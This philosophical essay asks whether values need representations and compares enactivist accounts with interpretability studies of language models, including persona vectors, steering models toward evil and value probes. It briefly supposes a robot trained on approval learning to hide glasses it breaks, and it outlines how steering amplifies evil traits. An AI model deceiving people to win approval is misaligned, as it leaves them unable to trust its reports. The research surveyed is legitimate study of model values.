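In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder gave what became the standard example of control without representation, the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. A mill engine had to turn at a steady speed although the steam pressure varied and workers kept connecting and disconnecting machines. In Watt's design, the engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, which partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. A programmer might have a device measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed and calculate a correction before each adjustment of the valve, but the governor does none of this.

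At a constant speed, the arms settle at an angle θ from the vertical given by

cos θ = g / (lω<sup>2</sup>),

where g is the strength of gravity, l is the length of the arms and ω is the speed of the spindle in radians per second. With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 44 degrees at 50 turns a minute and 60 degrees at 60 turns.

Van Gelder argued that the angle of the governor's arms does not represent the engine's speed, because each continuously changes the other. The philosopher William Bechtel replied that it does, since the valve opens by the right amount only because the angle varies with the speed. Bechtel is right that a rusted arm would make the valve open by the wrong amount, much as a false report would lead a person to act wrongly. But the arms cannot stand for the speed of an engine that is no longer attached, so they are at most a minimal kind of representation, like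 *the-bee-I-am-chasing* in the program Pengi.

Nothing in the governor represents the desired speed either, yet few people would say that it wants the engine to run at 60 turns a minute. The engine merely settles at a speed, and if workers connect more machines, it settles at a slightly lower one and stays there. In 1890 the psychologist William James suggested telling pursuit from settling by what happens when something is in the way. Iron filings drawn to a magnet stay pressed against a card that covers it, whereas Romeo climbs over a wall that separates him from Juliet. By this test, a governor with a broken linkage was only settling, because it has no other way to slow the engine, while a rabbit that cannot reach a carrot from one side and tries the other is pursuing it.

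By this test, AlphaZero has goals too. Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018), in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, also require that the goal be the agent's own. As enactivists, they think that a living thing has goals of its own because it keeps itself alive, whereas a computer, like a thermostat, gets its goals from a designer and so needs representations to pursue them.

Since people also pursue things that do nothing for their survival, Kiverstein and Rietveld add that a person is a bundle of self-sustaining patterns of activity, which the biologist Francisco Varela called *micro-identities*. Someone sitting down to a family dinner is ready to pull out a chair, pick up a fork and talk, and the dinner depends on other routines such as shopping and cooking. On this view, a goal could be any pattern an agent acts to keep going, by new means if the old ones fail. This use of new means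 distinguishes a family that keeps up its dinners through a power cut from a mechanical governor. But the account fits an addict's evening routine equally well, and the addict may be pursuing something bad.

### Comfortable and wrong

Representations make it easy to say what the addict's mistake is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Phenomenology* (2021) describes the common assumption that experiences have accuracy conditions. For example, an experience of a red object on a table is accurate only if the object is red. Some philosophers think people can perceive right and wrong in the same way. If a man watches someone torture an animal and sees harmless fun, his experience is inaccurate, however content he feels.

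Kiverstein and Rietveld need another kind of error. They hold that an agent's dealings with its surroundings go well or badly depending on how they affect the way it keeps itself going. In an example they borrow, a patient with a deadly illness takes increasing doses of a poisonous drug until the body depends on it. The drug is then no longer a poison for that patient. This is reasonable for a drug that saves a life, but by the same standard, a chatbot becomes good for a lonely man once he depends on it to fill his evenings.

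An account of values without representations can better explain mistakes by appealing to shared practices. At dinner people drink from their own glasses, so a guest who drinks from a neighbour's has made a mistake even if he feels at ease. A whole practice can also fail at its own purpose. For centuries doctors bled their patients skilfully and with the approval of other doctors, but it did most patients no good. The doctors failed at medicine's purpose, whether or not they had an inner description of health.

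It is harder to explain what is wrong with a practice that achieves a bad purpose. Slave owners who approved of one another could pass the Dreyfus brothers' test for moral expertise, and their practice could also achieve its purpose. To call them wrong, we need a standard from outside their practice, such as what it did to the people they enslaved. Those people's resistance gave the owners evidence of this, but an agent tuned only to the owners' practice would treat the resistance as a disturbance to put down. The account therefore has to explain how an agent could come to treat a disturbance as a reason to change.

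### Promises and people not yet born

In 1994 the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio complained that opponents of representation had chosen easy examples, such as a governor, which is always attached to the engine it regulates. They called a problem *representation-hungry* if it involves things that are absent, do not exist, or share only an abstract property, such as belonging to the Pope. Many moral problems are of this kind. A woman who promised a dying friend that she would pay for his daughter's schooling has to consider a man who is now dead and school years that have not happened yet. An engineer who designs a store for nuclear waste has to protect people who will not be born for thousands of years.

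Kiverstein and Rietveld accept the challenge and define a representation as a state that stands in for something absent and can be wrong about it. Their answer relies on affordances, the possibilities for action that surroundings offer. Suppose a man in his office has to catch the 17.30 train from a station across town. He can't see the train, but he can see his watch, then his office door, then the usual street. He deals with the absent train by coordinating a series of present activities with it. The woman could keep her promise in a similar way, using a regular bank payment and the daughter's letters.

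Memory is harder to explain this way. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro described picturing the house where he grew up, with a Jimi Hendrix poster on his bedroom wall. Kiverstein and Rietveld say that he re-enacts seeing the poster by getting ready to respond to it as he used to, though the poster is absent and he doesn't move. They think that seeing involves no representation, so re-enacting it involves none either, and his old skill is enough to produce the experience. But this readiness occurs without the poster, and they allow that it may not match the past if he misremembers, so it seems to meet their own definition of a representation.

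People not yet born are a harder case still, because nobody has ever seen them. Kiverstein and Rietveld only sketch an account of abstract thought, which they plan to fill in later. On their account, adults use language to draw children's attention to likenesses that nobody can see, and children learn to go on in the same way. So the engineer might care about future people because she belongs to a community that talks about them and makes laws to protect them. This may well be how she came to care, but it does not explain how she realises, alone at her desk, that a new design would leak in three thousand years.

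Two other enactivists, Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, reject representation less completely than their reputation suggests. Their 2013 book *Radicalizing Enactivism* argues that basic minds have no content, meaning that their states do not present the world as being one way or another. A tree's rings vary with its age, but they are neither true nor false. Hutto and Myin see no good explanation of how a similar correlation in the brain could give a brain state content. *Extensive enactivism* (2014) describes radical approaches of this kind as denying that cognition "fundamentally" involves representations with content. But Hutto and Myin accept that content arises once people share a language. Since promising normally takes language, even they can allow that the woman represents what she promised.

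Neither reply has settled the matter. Alva Noë, whose enactivism Hutto and Myin criticised as too moderate, was not persuaded that theirs could succeed. In *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, Facchin (2026) grants that attempts to meet the challenge have not convinced its supporters, and proposes to defuse it instead.

### When values conflict

Suppose the woman's son falls ill, and she cannot pay for both his treatment and the school fees. An agent without representations would feel pulled toward both, and presumably the stronger pull would win. Her son is coughing in the next room and her friend is dead, so the pull toward her son would probably be stronger. But the strength of a pull depends on how near and vivid its object is, which is a poor guide to how much that object should count.

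Kiverstein and Rietveld can answer that skilled people respond to many possibilities at once and look for the best grip on all of them. For example, she might ask the school to wait a year. Much practical wisdom consists of finding such solutions, and she would not have found this one in a table of values. But if the school refuses, she has to compare an obligation in her immediate situation with one outside it.

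It is also hard to explain how values could change *for the better*, since being satisfied with a change doesn't make it an improvement. The philosopher Charles Taylor, who later wrote a book with Dreyfus, suggested judging the step from one view to another. The step is a gain if it clears up a confusion or makes someone face what they had been avoiding, and the reverse step would not. For example, a father who demands silence at dinner for his children's good may come to see that he was protecting his own mood. His new view explains his old one, and the explanation would not work in reverse. He can see this without a table of values, but he has to keep his old view in mind after giving it up, which is another representation-hungry task.

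Societies have changed their values partly through pictures and words about absent people. In 1788 British campaigners against the slave trade published a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* that showed people packed side by side below deck. It moved people who had never seen a slave ship because they took it as a picture of one. A follower of Kiverstein and Rietveld could point out that the diagram was in people's surroundings rather than in their heads, but would still have to explain how people took it as a picture of a ship they had never seen.

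### Joining in and being corrected

Kiverstein and Rietveld think that what people care about largely reflects the practices they take part in. A machine might therefore pick up human values by joining in. Suppose a household robot reaches for a guest's glass, someone moves the glass away, and the robot learns to leave it alone. The robot needs neither a written rule nor a description of good manners to learn this.

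Moving the glass corrects the robot only if the robot's response changes as a result. Children are ready for such lessons because other people's responses matter to them very early. In 1978 the psychologist Edward Tronick and colleagues asked mothers to face their babies without moving or responding. The babies tried to win back their mothers' attention, and when this failed they turned away. Engineers would have to give a robot some equivalent of this concern, for example by rewarding it when people approve of what it does, and it might then learn to hide the glasses it breaks. Children do this too, and parents spend years teaching them to admit it. Developers could train one robot this way and copy it, but they would also copy any fault they had missed.

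Engineers who teach a network values through shared practice and correction cannot make sure that it forms no representations of them. A network trained on lists of Othello moves came to represent the board, though nobody told it to. Practice and correction shape what a network does, but they do not determine how it does it. Engineers can teach values without writing them down, but they would have to examine the trained network to find out whether it represents them.

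### Questionnaires and equations

The governor shows that people can check a machine that has no readable representations. In 1868 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell used the equations of governors to work out when they would hold a steady speed and when their swings would keep growing. But a governor has only a few moving parts, and nobody can work out from the equations of a network with billions of connections whether it will keep a promise.

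The alternative is to test behaviour. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) describes a survey of 106 language models, each given about 300,000 queries. The researchers had marked each question as counting for or against one or more of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, and they added up each model's answers into ten scores. A survey this large gives a good picture of what models answer, but some models defend a belief in debate that has little effect on how they later learn. To test a robot that doesn't speak, researchers would have to stage situations instead, and they could never stage every possible one.

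### Directions for evil and honesty

Researchers can also look for values inside a model. In "Persona Vectors" (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a way to find traits such as evil or sycophancy in a language model's activity. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted it to models that have only learned to predict text:

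1. They have the model continue texts about a character who means to cause harm, and matching texts about a harmless one. They use 20 situations, such as finding a neighbour's wallet, each with five wordings.
2. A second model scores the continuations for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard the poor ones.
3. They average the model's activity in one layer for each kind of text, and subtract the harmless average from the evil one. The result is a *persona vector*, which marks a direction in the model's activity.
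4. They add a scaled copy of this vector to the model's activity while it responds to neutral prompts, and check whether its answers become more evil. Researchers call this *steering*.

Suppose activity consisted of only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for evil texts and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The vector is the difference, (4, 0), and adding a quarter of it changes an activity of (3, 6) to (4, 6). In OLMo-3, an open model, steering raised the average evil score from 1.6 to about 14 out of 100.

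Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract the vectors after only 0.22 per cent of the model's training on text, and these early vectors still steered the finished assistant. The later training that made the model an assistant mostly changed how strongly it expressed these traits. This fits the evidence from emergent misalignment that reward can bring out a character the model has already learned from text.

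Other researchers have looked for values rather than bad traits. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) traces individual values to particular attention calculations inside a model. When the researchers strengthened the calculations tied to honesty in one model, the model replaced an untruthful answer with a true one.

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, studied requests that bring values into conflict. One request was for a way to knock down a wasp nest above the front door tonight, which sets helpfulness against avoiding harm. They give each of ten values a number on a shared direction, and predict which value will win by multiplying the difference between the two numbers by the model's activity along that direction. Suppose avoiding harm has 0.3 and helpfulness has −0.5, a difference of 0.8. If the activity is 2, the prediction is 1.6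 in favour of avoiding harm. If another request produces an activity of −1, the prediction is 0.8 in favour of helpfulness. The outcome depends on the request as well as the numbers, so the numbers are not a fixed ranking of the values.

Che and Wu tested these predictions on pairs of values whose outcomes they had not used to fit the numbers. Given one answer that went against the stated priority and one that respected it, the method told them apart 69 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They also steered one model along the shared direction, and a judge scored its answers from −100 (wholly for one value) to 100 (wholly for the other). Reversing the steering changed the score by 42.8 points on average, compared with 3.2 for random directions. The predictions were weaker when two protective values conflicted, such as fairness and privacy,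 so the shared direction may mostly separate caution from doing what the user asks.

### What steering leaves open

A direction in a model can change its answers without capturing the value it seems to stand for. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested this with a version of Schwartz's theory that arranges 20 values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as two kinds of benevolence, go together, while opposite values conflict. Neighbours are 18 degrees apart, and the expected similarity of two values is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.95 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. The researchers found a direction for each value and checked whether the similarities between the directions matched the expected ones.

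The answer depended on how they found the directions. Methods that compare a model's activity on contrasting answers, as Chen's does, gave correlations of 0.27 to 0.51 with the theory. Methods that search for any vector that produces the desired answers gave correlations of 0.03 to 0.12, which could be chance, yet their vectors steered the chosen value about as well. Only vectors from the first group also strengthened compatible values and weakened opposed ones, as the theory predicts. Training the model as an assistant reduced the best correlation from 0.51 to 0.33. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) also cites a mathematical proof that steering vectors are not uniquely identifiable, so finding one that works does not show that the model relies on it.

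Conversely, researchers can sometimes read a state but not use it to steer the model. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that a model's activity just before it acted correlated at 0.77 with how settled it was on one action. Yet when the researchers pushed the activity in a direction associated with a particular action, the model switched to that action in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as after a random push. Their push may have been too crude, but the result is a reason not to assume that whatever researchers can read in a model also guides its behaviour.

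### In which sense models represent values

Language models represent values in the loose sense, since training has left traces that guide their behaviour. Showing that they do so in the strict sense takes more evidence, because a representation must also be capable of error and usable when the thing it represents is absent. *BACH-V* (2026) supplies some of that evidence. The researchers trained *probes*, simple tools that each detect a particular value in a model's activity. A probe for one value responded to abstract explanations of that value, descriptions of concrete events and reasoning about decisions. Steering the model along the directions the probes identified changed how it judged events and what it decided. The model therefore has states that connect the idea of a value with particular cases, which Clark and Toribio's abstract problems require. The cases are also absent, since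 the model only reads about them.

Whether such a state can be wrong is more open to dispute. Suppose a con man's letter activates a model's state for honesty, and the model advises its user to lend him money. It is natural to say that the model has represented him as honest when he isn't. Hutto and Myin could object that the state merely correlates with honest-sounding text, as a tree's rings correlate with its age. But unlike the rings, the state has a function in the system, and the advice is wrong because the state is wrong. On balance, present models probably represent values in the strict sense.

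A system can represent a value without having it, just as a novelist can understand a murderer without wanting to kill. Even a well-behaved model has a direction in its activations that represents evil. Researchers can change a model's behavior by steering it along such a direction, but that doesn't show that the model relies on the direction when nobody is steering it. To find out what the model values, they would have to know which states it relies on without steering. Che and Wu say that this mechanism remains to be identified.

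### Skill first, representation later

Many philosophers take the middle position that people begin with skilled responses and add representations for tasks that need them. A man who visits his mother every Sunday usually just goes, but when a strike stops the trains, he has to think about his promise to her and find another way to keep it. Kiverstein and Rietveld reject this division because they see no sharp line between the two kinds of activity. An expert ice climber prepares for the whole route while making the next move. But the two kinds can still differ without a sharp line between them, as day and night do.

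The middle position explains promises, comparisons and second thoughts much better than skill alone does, and it keeps Dreyfus's point that people cope with most of life without consulting a description of it. It does not explain why the man cares about his promise, since he could represent it perfectly and still stay at home. His concern would have to come from his years with his mother, or from something else that makes her matter to him.

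If the middle position is right about people, language models seem to develop in a different order, starting with representations that people add later. A child gets upset at being left out long before learning the word "unfair", whereas a language model first learns from text how people use the word, and its developers then train it to treat people fairly. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract persona vectors from OLMo-3 almost as soon as it wrote coherently, so they found no early stage of skill without representation, though their method could not have detected one before the model wrote coherently.
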